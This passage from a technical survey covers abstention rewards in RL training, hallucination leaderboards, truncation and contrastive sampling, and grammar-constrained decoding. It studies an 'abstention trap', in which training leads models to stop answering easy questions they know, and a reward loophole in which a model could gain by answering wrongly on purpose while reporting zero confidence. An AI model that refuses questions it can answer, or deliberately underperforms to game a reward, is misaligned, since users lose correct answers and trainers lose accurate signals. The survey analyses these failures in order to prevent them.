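Both pushes are towards answering, but they fade when $v$ is low, which is when they are most needed. If each question had its own $v$, this wouldn't matter much, because $v$ would never fall that low for the easy questions. In a network that shares parameters between questions, the hard questions lower $v$ for the easy ones too. Che and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model if answering everything would lose points on average. Under their conditions, the average loss per question shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The average reward therefore rises towards zero, and a developer watching only that curve would see steady improvement while the model stops answering.

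Measuring the KL penalty from the original model, as $D(q_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$, keeps the model answering some of the time, because the penalty in this direction grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard factual questions, using an estimator that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of them right. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly and took about 6,000 steps to recover.

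The researchers built the training mixture so that a model would lose points by answering everything. TruthRL avoided the same problem partly because its penalty for a wrong answer was only 1 and because, with retrieved documents, Llama already gave more right answers than wrong ones on one of the main benchmarks before training.

### Tying the reward to what the model knows

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, bases the reward for abstaining on the other answers in the sampled group. "I don't know" receives −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one sampled answer is right, and +1 if none is.

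This lowers the threshold for answering. If the other seven answers in a group of eight are all attempts, an attempt earns +1 with probability $c$, and "I don't know" earns +1 with probability $(1-c)^7$. These probabilities are equal at about $c=20\%$, well below the 50% threshold of the ordinary three-outcome reward.

On its own, this reward would still favour abstention in groups without a right answer. Training therefore begins with a stage in which half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which produces no update in such groups. The second stage uses the new reward throughout. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's results were as follows, with the last two columns giving right answers minus $\lambda$ times wrong ones:

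| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three-outcome reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL regained some of the right answers lost under the three-outcome reward, but it also gave more wrong ones. It scores higher than the three-outcome model if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, but lower if a wrong answer loses three times as many. The first stage also has to preserve some abstention. When it used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped answering "I don't know" and never resumed, much like Granite on mathematics.

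Zhang and colleagues instead measure the model's success rate $p$ on each question before training and set the reward for refusing at $1-p^{\gamma}$. They lower this reward further when the model refuses too often across a batch. With $\gamma=0.2$, the reward for refusing is 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. After the preliminary fine-tuning, this search model answered 52.9% of questions correctly and was right on 66.2% of its attempts, compared with 48.8% and 64.9% under a fixed refusal reward of 0.2.

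*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rewards unchanged and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of "I don't know", where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts in the group that were right. With six right answers and one wrong, this lowers the advantage from −0.90 to −1.61. But it raises the advantage in groups with no right answers, where the abstention trap begins. In a single training run, the method was better than the three-outcome reward at recognising when to abstain on only 17 of 31 test sets.

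### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $r$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, it earns

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-r)^2$$

Because of the squared term, the expected reward is highest at $r=c$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. Developers choose a threshold only when they deploy the model and suppress answers whose confidence falls below it, so the same trained model can be used with any penalty for wrong answers.

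The bonus $\alpha$ for being right is necessary. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores at most 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Any $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive at every level of confidence.

On the same mixture of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, this reward increased the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably.

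### Stating the target in the prompt

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, keep abstention as an action but let the user specify how reliable the answers should be. The prompt contains a target $p$, and training uses the penalty $\lambda=p/(1-p)$, so targets of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

An earlier method had tried this, but its models ignored the target. He et al. attribute this to dividing by the standard deviation. In a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.38 and the "I don't know" gets +2.65, whether the target is 50% or 90%. The penalty can affect the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Che et al. found a related distortion. When only one response in a group attempts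 an answer, its advantage has the same size for any penalty, so training behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1 and encourages the model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The new method, RLEC, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. The advantage of "I don't know" in that group is then 0.875 at a target of 50% and 7.875 at 90%. Such large values can destabilise training, and the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by $(1-p)^b$ and raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. The threshold stays at $p$ because every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. When $b$ reaches 1, a right answer gets a reward of $1-p$ and a wrong one gets $-p$.

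Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B-Base's abstention rate from 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from 68% to 81%. On hard competition problems, wrong answers declined much faster than right ones as the target rose. RLEC didn't lead the model to abstain on every question, perhaps because a tenth of the training prompts had a target of zero, at which answering always scores at least as well as abstaining.

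Setting a target does not guarantee that the model will meet it. Accuracy was 81% against a target of 90%, and on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, it fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. The model could answer only about 5% of those questions correctly and overestimated its accuracy. He and colleagues also compared RLEC with a method that reports its confidence. Averaged over all targets and questions, the confidence-reporting method scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), while RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236).

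### Knowing more and speaking less

A model that makes fewer errors after training may have learned more answers, or it may just answer less often. Researchers can separate the two by making it answer every question. When made to do so, the Qwen3-8B model that Chen and colleagues trained scored 20.2% on PopQA before training and 20.6% after. It had learned when to say "I don't know", but hardly any new answers.

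Public rankings show the same distinction. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and reports accuracy, a net score that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, and a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore answered about 12% of questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 57%, meaning that when it didn't know the answer, it guessed more often than it abstained.

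Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, was next at 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked a model with one billion parameters first on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. Models that small can't store many facts, so their low rates must come mostly from abstaining.

The leading models also now answer more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and about 24% wrong in September, and its successor reached 79% on a harder version of the test. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of the 36 or more leading models in a 2025 comparison had negative net scores, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

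Progress on abstention is less steady. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. On such questions, the newer model would be better for a user who doesn't mind errors, but Mythos 5 would be better if a wrong answer did three or nine times as much harm as a right answer did good.

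## Removing unlikely tokens during sampling

A sampler can reduce errors without further training by never drawing the least likely tokens. Each of these has a tiny probability, but a long text gives many chances to draw one. Suppose that at each step 0.1% of the probability falls on tokens that would turn the text into nonsense. The chance of drawing at least one of them in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

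This is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

One unlikely token can also spoil the text that follows. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) demonstrates this with a model that predicts each word from the previous four and adds a little probability to every word in the vocabulary. When the model draws a word that never followed those four in its data, the next four-word context is also new to it, so it can sample only from the added probability. One sample starts by describing a medical disorder and ends in strings like "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth focused".

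### Five rules for cutting the tail

Truncation sampling chooses a set $A$ of allowed tokens at each step, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$q_A(v)=\frac{q(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}q(u)}\qquad\text{for } v\in A$$

The rules differ in how they choose $A$:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
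- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as probable as the most probable one.
- Epsilon sampling keeps every token with a probability above a fixed $\varepsilon$.
- Eta sampling lowers that cut-off when the probabilities are spread out. It keeps every token above $\min(\varepsilon,\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-H(q)})$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

This example uses two invented distributions over 50,000 words. The peaked one resembles what might follow "Donald": one word has 96%, three have 1% each, ten have 0.05% each, and the rest share 0.5%. The flat one resembles what might follow "The": 100 words have 0.5% each, 900 have 0.05% each, and the rest share 5%. We assume that the first 14 words in the peaked distribution and the first 1,000 in the flat one are acceptable, and that the rest are nonsense.

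| Rule | Words kept, peaked | Words kept, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 14 acceptable, 36 nonsense | 50 acceptable |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 1 acceptable | 1,000 acceptable |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 1 acceptable | 1,000 acceptable |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=0.0009$ | 4 acceptable | 100 acceptable |
| Eta, $\varepsilon=0.0009$ | 4 acceptable | 1,000 acceptable |

Top-k keeps too many words in the peaked distribution and too few in the flat one. The 36 nonsense words it keeps do little harm, since their combined probability is only about 0.0004%, but excluding 950 acceptable words from the flat distribution greatly reduces coverage. Top-p and min-p adapt to the flat distribution but allow only one word in the peaked one. Epsilon sampling has the opposite weakness, as it is too strict for the flat distribution. Eta sampling does best here because its cut-off falls from 0.09% in the peaked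 distribution to 0.0035% in the flat one.

Two newer rules need less tuning. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the cut-off at the sum of the squared probabilities. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tokens by score, divides each gap between neighbours by its rank, and cuts at the largest result. Both rules keep one word from the first distribution and 100 from the second, so they are stricter than eta sampling on these two distributions.

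### The smoothing account

Hewitt and colleagues justify cutting the tail by treating the model as a mixture of the true source and almost uniform noise $u$:

$$q=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)u$$

Cross-entropy training encourages models to add noise, a small probability on implausible words, because the loss is much larger when a model gives almost no probability to a plausible word than when it gives a little to implausible ones. On this account, truncation should keep words with some probability under the true distribution $p$ and drop those whose probability comes only from noise.

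Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the noise is exactly uniform over 50,000 words. A nonsense word then has a probability of $0.2/50{,}000$, or 0.0004%, and any word above that level must have some probability under the true source. Top-p is therefore clearly wrong to drop the words with 1% probability each in the peaked distribution. Eta sampling also assumes that the noise is weaker when many continuations are possible, which Hewitt and colleagues say is probably their "most tenuous assumption".

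Words that are correct but very rare are hard to separate from nonsense. If the true source gives a word a probability of 0.0001%, the model gives it 0.00048%. If the noise varies by a quarter from word to word, nonsense words range from 0.0003% to 0.0005%. A cut-off that removes all the nonsense may therefore remove the rare word too. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because a word's true probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, more correct words are lost than the theory requires, because a cut-off of 0.09% is more than 200 times the noise level in this example.

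Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often truncation removes words that people actually choose. They took 5,261 human-written texts from fiction, Wikipedia and the news and checked at each position whether the writer's token would have survived. The table gives averages over five open models:

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept |
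|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=0.0003$ | 4.2% | 91 |
| Eta, $\varepsilon=0.0009$ | 5.3% | 89 |

If exclusions were independent, a sampler that excluded 8% of the tokens in human text would be unable to produce about four in five 20-token human sentences. The excluded tokens are mostly in content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, top-k with $k=10$ excluded 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words. Epsilon and eta sampling did better than top-p relative to the number of tokens they kept, which supports the principle that a sampler should keep words whose probability is well above the noise.

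The same data suggest that the noise is small. Top-p with $p=0.9$ removed about 8% of the models' probability and 8.8% of the human tokens. If the removed part were mostly noise, writers would choose from it much less often than the models' probabilities imply. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this match doesn't prove the models are calibrated, and it was measured in contexts that people wrote. The published figures are also consistent with noise of a few tenths of a percent per token, which is enough to spoil most 1,000-token texts.

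The idea that errors are uniform noise fits stray words better than plausible errors. Impossible endings that suit the topic, such as a parking ticket given "by the brake", are not spread evenly over the vocabulary, so a cut-off designed to remove uniform noise leaves them in.

### How much the choice of rule matters

In Hewitt and colleagues' tests, the Mauve score of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model rose from 0.85 with plain sampling to between 0.92 and 0.94 with each of four tuned truncation rules. This agrees with the MixCE experiments, where tuned top-p sampling closed much of the gap between training methods.

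Differences between the rules were easier to see in long texts. Readers shown a document's opening and an ending from each sampler chose eta sampling's ending 159 times and top-p's 118 times. Eta sampling also reduced repetition. When the prompt ended in a phrase repeated several times, the model kept repeating it in 26% of completions with eta sampling and 47% with top-p. But when a prompt listed countries with their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital for the next country, while eta sampling also allowed other continuations. Keeping low-probability words can therefore help in a story but may cause errors in a factual answer.

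Claims for min-p have held up less well. The 2024 paper that introduced the rule reported better quality and diversity than top-p in a human study and on several benchmarks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human study's data and found that the paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests. The min-p researchers then ran a second human study, in which min-p scored higher than the other samplers only in settings where every sampler did worse than it did elsewhere.

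Unequal tuning can also make one sampler look better than another, since the best result from many settings tends to be higher than the best from a few. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore gave each sampler the same number of settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, it scored higher on two of 12 models. The researchers acknowledge that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where all the samplers perform worse.

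High temperatures are where truncation has the most to do. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that requires reasoning. Developers' default temperatures are mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, so La Rosa used 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Between the lowest and the highest, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. Ten of the models also ran with top-k, top-p, min-p and a fourth rule:

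| Models | Temperature | Largest gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Six stable models | 0.7 and 1.0 | 3.3 points |
| Six stable models | 1.3 | 9.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a fragile model | 0.7 and 1.0 | 11.2 points |
| Three other fragile models | 1.3 | 21.3 points |

The first row is the best of 96 comparisons, and La Rosa gives it an upper confidence bound of 9 points. For the fragile models at temperature 1.3, the best rule for each test restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7, but La Rosa identified that rule only after seeing the results.

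The lost answers mostly ran to the length limit or never stated a conclusion. The share of completed but wrong answers did not rise with temperature. Truncation therefore helped models finish their answers, but there is little sign that it corrected mistaken reasoning. Each test used only 50 questions, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the largest systems or about creative writing.

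At high temperatures, it also matters whether the sampler truncates before or after applying the temperature. In the "chilling a drink using" example, top-p with $p=0.95$ keeps "ice" and "snow" at temperature 1 but also "fire" at temperature 2. Truncating first excludes "fire". With min-k, the order doesn't matter, because changing the temperature rescales all the gaps between logits by the same factor and leaves the cut in the same place.

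### Contrastive decoding

Truncation uses only one model's probabilities. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, add a second, weaker model, on the grounds that loops and loss of topic are more common in small models than in large ones. A continuation that the small model favours much more strongly is therefore suspect. Each token gets the score

$$s(v)=\begin{cases}\log q_{\text{strong}}(v)-\log q_{\text{weak}}(v)&\text{if } q_{\text{strong}}(v)\ge\alpha\max_u q_{\text{strong}}(u)\\-\infty&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

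and the decoder searches for the text with the highest total. The condition is the same cut-off as in min-p, here with $\alpha=0.1$.

The subtraction needs the cut-off to work. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the strong model gives the absurd token "NetMessage" a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ and the weak model gives it $8\times10^{-14}$. Its score, the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, is 10.6, the highest of any token. Conversely, a correct token can score too low when the choice is easy. Both models complete "unic" with "orn" about 99% of the time, so "orn" scores only 0.0006. The cut-off removes "NetMessage" in the first case and leaves "orn" as the only candidate in the second. When Li and colleagues dropped the cut-off, the Mauve score fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

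With the cut-off, the method produced more coherent text than sampling. Using the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B and a version about a hundred times smaller, it scored 0.91 on Mauve for Wikipedia text, against 0.89 for top-p, and stayed closer to the topic of the prompt. Across several datasets and models, readers chose its text as more coherent 2.6 times as often as they chose top-p's. The improvement didn't extend to summarisation, where the outputs a small model rates most probable are often good.

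### Doubts about the contrast

Researchers later adapted the method to models that describe images, where a common error is to mention an object that isn't there. The weak model is the same network given a damaged input, such as a noisy image. In theory, the damage makes the network rely more on what usually appears in such scenes, so subtracting the resulting scores from those for the original image should remove objects that are mentioned only because they are typical.

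*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traces the reported improvements to two side effects, one of which comes from the cut-off. When asked whether an image contained a cell phone, LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$, the cut-off is 9.12%, which removes "Yes" before any subtraction takes place.

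The other side effect was that, when the model always picked its most probable answer, the contrast made "Yes" more common whether or not the object was present. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set where the model had said "Yes" too rarely, and lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on one where it had said "Yes" too often. Adding an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible gave gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

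Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism to free descriptions of 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an absent object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
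| Contrast with the least informative image tokens | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best throughout, and the cut-off alone beat both contrastive methods on two of the three models. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size. On LLaVA, this reduced the first method's error rate from 57.2% to 51.4% and barely changed the second's. The original contrast raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them.

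This is strong evidence against these particular methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *CONCOR* (2026) argues that the usual tests can make a method look better or worse than it is, because decoding settings and a bias towards one answer affect the results. It directly measures how the contrast changes the gap between correct and hallucinated candidates, and reports substantial differences between methods. The criticism also doesn't automatically apply to long stories and articles, where greedy decoding is a poor substitute. With OPT-13B, greedy decoding produced such repetitive text that its Mauve scores were between 0.05 and 0.3.

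Finding a weak model that provides useful contrast has also been difficult for text generation. DoLa uses the model's own earlier layers as the weak model, but according to *PruneCD* (2025), their predictions often provide too little contrast to correct the hallucinations of greedy decoding.

### Falsehoods with high probability

Truncation cannot remove a falsehood that is the model's most probable answer. Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the most probable token, and epsilon and eta sampling normally fall back on it if nothing passes the cut-off. Take the model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 80% of the time:

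| Decoding | Sydney | Canberra (correct) | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 80.8% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Top-p with $p=0.8$, or greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Removing "Vienna" helps slightly, but a stricter cut removes the correct answer and makes the error certain.

Contrastive decoding can reorder the candidates, but only according to how the two models' probabilities differ, regardless of which answer is correct. If the weak model gives "Sydney" 90% and "Canberra" 8%, the scores are −0.12 and 0.87, and the method picks "Canberra". If the weak model is more accurate on geography and gives them 60% and 30%, the scores are 0.29 and −0.46, and the method picks "Sydney", which is wrong.

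Removing unlikely tokens helps little when the model never learned the fact in question. If the model gives all 365 possible birthdays equal probability, min-p keeps them all, and so does epsilon sampling with a cut-off of 0.09%. Top-k with $k=50$ keeps 50 arbitrary dates, and the chance of drawing the right one is still 1 in 365 on average.

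## Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, a program called a constrainer checks which tokens could come next under the rules of a formal language, such as JSON or TypeScript, and the sampler removes all the others. This step, called masking, works like truncation sampling, except that the cut depends on the rules instead of the probabilities. Using a parser makes it possible to distinguish a missing brace from a rare word, which a probability cut-off can't do.

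### Masking with a parser

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the standard definition. If $V$ is the set of valid outputs and $x$ is the text so far, the constrainer should allow the tokens

$$A(x)=\{v:\ xvy\in V\ \text{for some text } y\}$$

For the strings of ten braces, the constrainer only has to count open braces and remaining positions. It allows a closing brace if at least one brace is open, and an opening brace if enough positions would remain to close every open brace. For a model that picks either brace with equal probability, the constrainer raises the share of matched strings from 4% to 100%.

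Programming languages need both a lexer, which groups characters into units such as numbers and operators, and a parser, which checks whether the units come in a permitted order. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) uses sums with parentheses as an example. A plus sign may follow either "1" or "(1", but a closing parenthesis may follow only "(1". A language model's tokens don't line up with the lexer's units, which complicates the check. One token may contain only the "tru" of "true", while another contains two closing brackets of different kinds. The constrainer also has to check tens of thousands of tokens within milliseconds, so practical tools work out much of the answer in advance.

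These shortcuts have caused errors. A checker is sound if every token it allows can still lead to valid text, and complete if it allows every such token. According to Bhat and colleagues, earlier work found fast tools that let invalid text through, tools that blocked valid tokens, and tools whose preparation never finished even for simple grammars. They wrote a computer-checked proof for one algorithm, GreatGramma, and found a bug in the published version that could let a text end in the middle of a unit. The corrected version is sound and complete under certain assumptions, including that whitespace can separate any two units without changing the meaning. This assumption may not hold for languages such as Python and YAML.

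Even perfect constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the model finishes generating. If the model reaches its length limit partway through a program, the output is only the beginning of a valid program and won't compile.

### The target and the distortion

The usual target for a constrained sampler is the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs and rescaled:

$$q(y\mid V)=\frac{q(y)}{Z}\ \text{ for } y\in V,\qquad Z=\sum_{y\in V}q(y)$$

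Here $Z$ is the model's validity. The target distribution is the same as for the hard filter in reward training. It excludes invalid outputs and preserves the relative probabilities of valid ones.

Masking generally produces something else. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. Masking divides by $Z_t$ at every step, so a valid output of $T$ tokens has probability

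$$q_{\text{mask}}(y)=\frac{q(y)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}$$

The target distribution divides the probability of every output by the same number, but masking divides it by a number that depends on the output. Masking therefore favours outputs that pass through points where the model puts most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1.

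| | 00000 | Each string starting with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a constraint | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Target | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Masking | 50% | 3.1% |

Both values are allowed for the first bit, so masking leaves it at 50–50. If the first bit is 0, every later bit must also be 0, so the mask doubles the probability of 0 at each of the four remaining steps and multiplies the probability of 00000 by 16. If the first bit is 1, the mask changes nothing. Every output is valid, but 00000 appears half the time instead of one time in 17.

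A sampler could avoid the distortion if it knew $c(x)$, the chance that the model, continuing freely from $x$, would end with a valid output. The right probability for the next token is

$$q(v\mid x,V)\propto q(v\mid x)\,c(xv)$$

In the example, $c$ is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the first bit its correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. Computing $c$ exactly for a realistic grammar would require summing the probabilities of far too many continuations.

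The distortion can also turn a nearly correct program into a wrong one. In an example from *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.4% to `matrix_rank`, a name that no longer works, 19.2% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something different. The mask allows the token "matrix", because some working names begin with it, and only later blocks "rank". The sampler can't go back by then, so `matrix_power` ends up with 57.7% and the correct function with 20.1%.

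### Rejection and learning from dead ends

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which draws outputs without a constraint until one is valid. Each attempt succeeds with probability $Z$, so the average number of attempts is $1/Z$. That is fewer than two for the five-bit strings, but 50 if 2% of the model's outputs are valid. In the latter case, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 attempts all fail. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the SQLite database engine. Only 2 of 500 fitted their grammar, or one valid script per 250 attempts.

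Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates $c$ from earlier samples. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that $c=1$ for every beginning the parser allows, so it draws the first sample just as masking would. It then subtracts the probability of each forbidden continuation it encountered and uses the lower estimates for the next sample. With the five-bit strings, drawing 00000 once lowers the estimate of $c$ after a 0 to its correct value of 1/16, and all later samples follow the target exactly.

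Real grammars have many more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to discover each error before it can avoid it. If errors are common, their number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the method becomes about as slow as rejection sampling. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. After 100 samples on the SQLite task, its output was further from the target than plain masking's.

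### Running several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion within a single request by writing several drafts, called particles, side by side. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted it to code and other structured text. The procedure repeats four steps:

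1. Extend each draft by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by $Z_t$, which undoes the division that masking performed.
3. Adjust the weight using any check that is too slow to run on every possible token, such as running the partial program on a test case.
4. If necessary, redraw the set of drafts in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.

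Suppose that five of ten drafts of the bit string start with 0 and five with 1, and that the sampler reweights them without redrawing. The first five each finish with weight 1/16 and the others with weight 1. The string 00000 then has $\frac{5/16}{5+5/16}=1/17$ of the total weight, which is its correct probability. The split will often differ by chance, so the method is exact only in the limit of many particles.

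Running ten particles takes roughly as much computation as ten generations. Lew and colleagues compare this to beam search, which keeps several of the most probable drafts at each step. Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. It let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size, and it needed five to ten times fewer particles than methods that apply the checks only to finished outputs. The methods that did best also came closest to the target distribution, which suggests that correcting the distortion helped. The slow checks, which plain masking can't use, also helped.

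### Revising a finished draft

The Markov chain method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues starts with one masked sample and revises it repeatedly. At each step, it cuts the current output $y$ at some point and regenerates the rest with the mask, which gives a new valid output $y'$. It accepts the revision with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{q(y')\,r(y\mid y')}{q(y)\,r(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

where $r(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current output is $y$. The unknown $Z$ cancels out of this ratio, so the sampler never has to compute it.

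In the simplest version, every proposal starts again from the first token. With the five-bit strings, the sampler always accepts a proposed move away from 00000 but accepts only one in 16 proposed moves to it. The chance that the current string is 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 7% after five and 5.9% after ten. Each step requires another generation, or part of one, but the user can stop at any time and still have a valid output.

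On a set of bit-vector problems, ten steps of this version reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. Two versions that kept part of the previous text reduced it by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4. The researchers also used the outputs as starting points for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by mutating test inputs. In one hour, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code with the version that led to the most branches, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. That version was the furthest of the three from the target distribution, so matching the model's distribution isn't always the best way to get useful variety.

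### Backtracking

AdapTrack can replace earlier tokens during generation. When the constrainer forbids a continuation, the sampler lowers its estimate of $c$ for the preceding text. It then keeps each earlier token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one. In the PyTorch example, blocking "rank" lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. The sampler therefore keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and otherwise samples another beginning, most likely the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

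The five-bit example shows why the arithmetic works. If the first bit is 0, four checks in turn lower its estimated probability from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. The probability that the sampler chooses 0 and keeps it throughout is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac35\times\tfrac59\times\tfrac9{17}=\tfrac1{17}$$

Unlike ASAp, the method gets the first sample right.

Li and colleagues compared masking with backtracking on 419 functions from version 1 of the TensorFlow library that are available in version 2 only under a longer name. For version 2, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B produced the correct name 7% of the time without a constraint, 18% with masking and 55% with backtracking. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. Backtracking required about 60% more calls to the model than masking in the version 2 test, and about 20% more when the short names were valid. Limiting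 backtracking to the last eight tokens preserved most of the benefit.

### Predicting dead ends from the parser's state

SHIM, the correction that Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, does most of its computation before anyone makes a request. A constrainer already tracks the text's position in the grammar, including which brackets are open and which operator names could start with the last few letters. SHIM uses this state to predict $c$.

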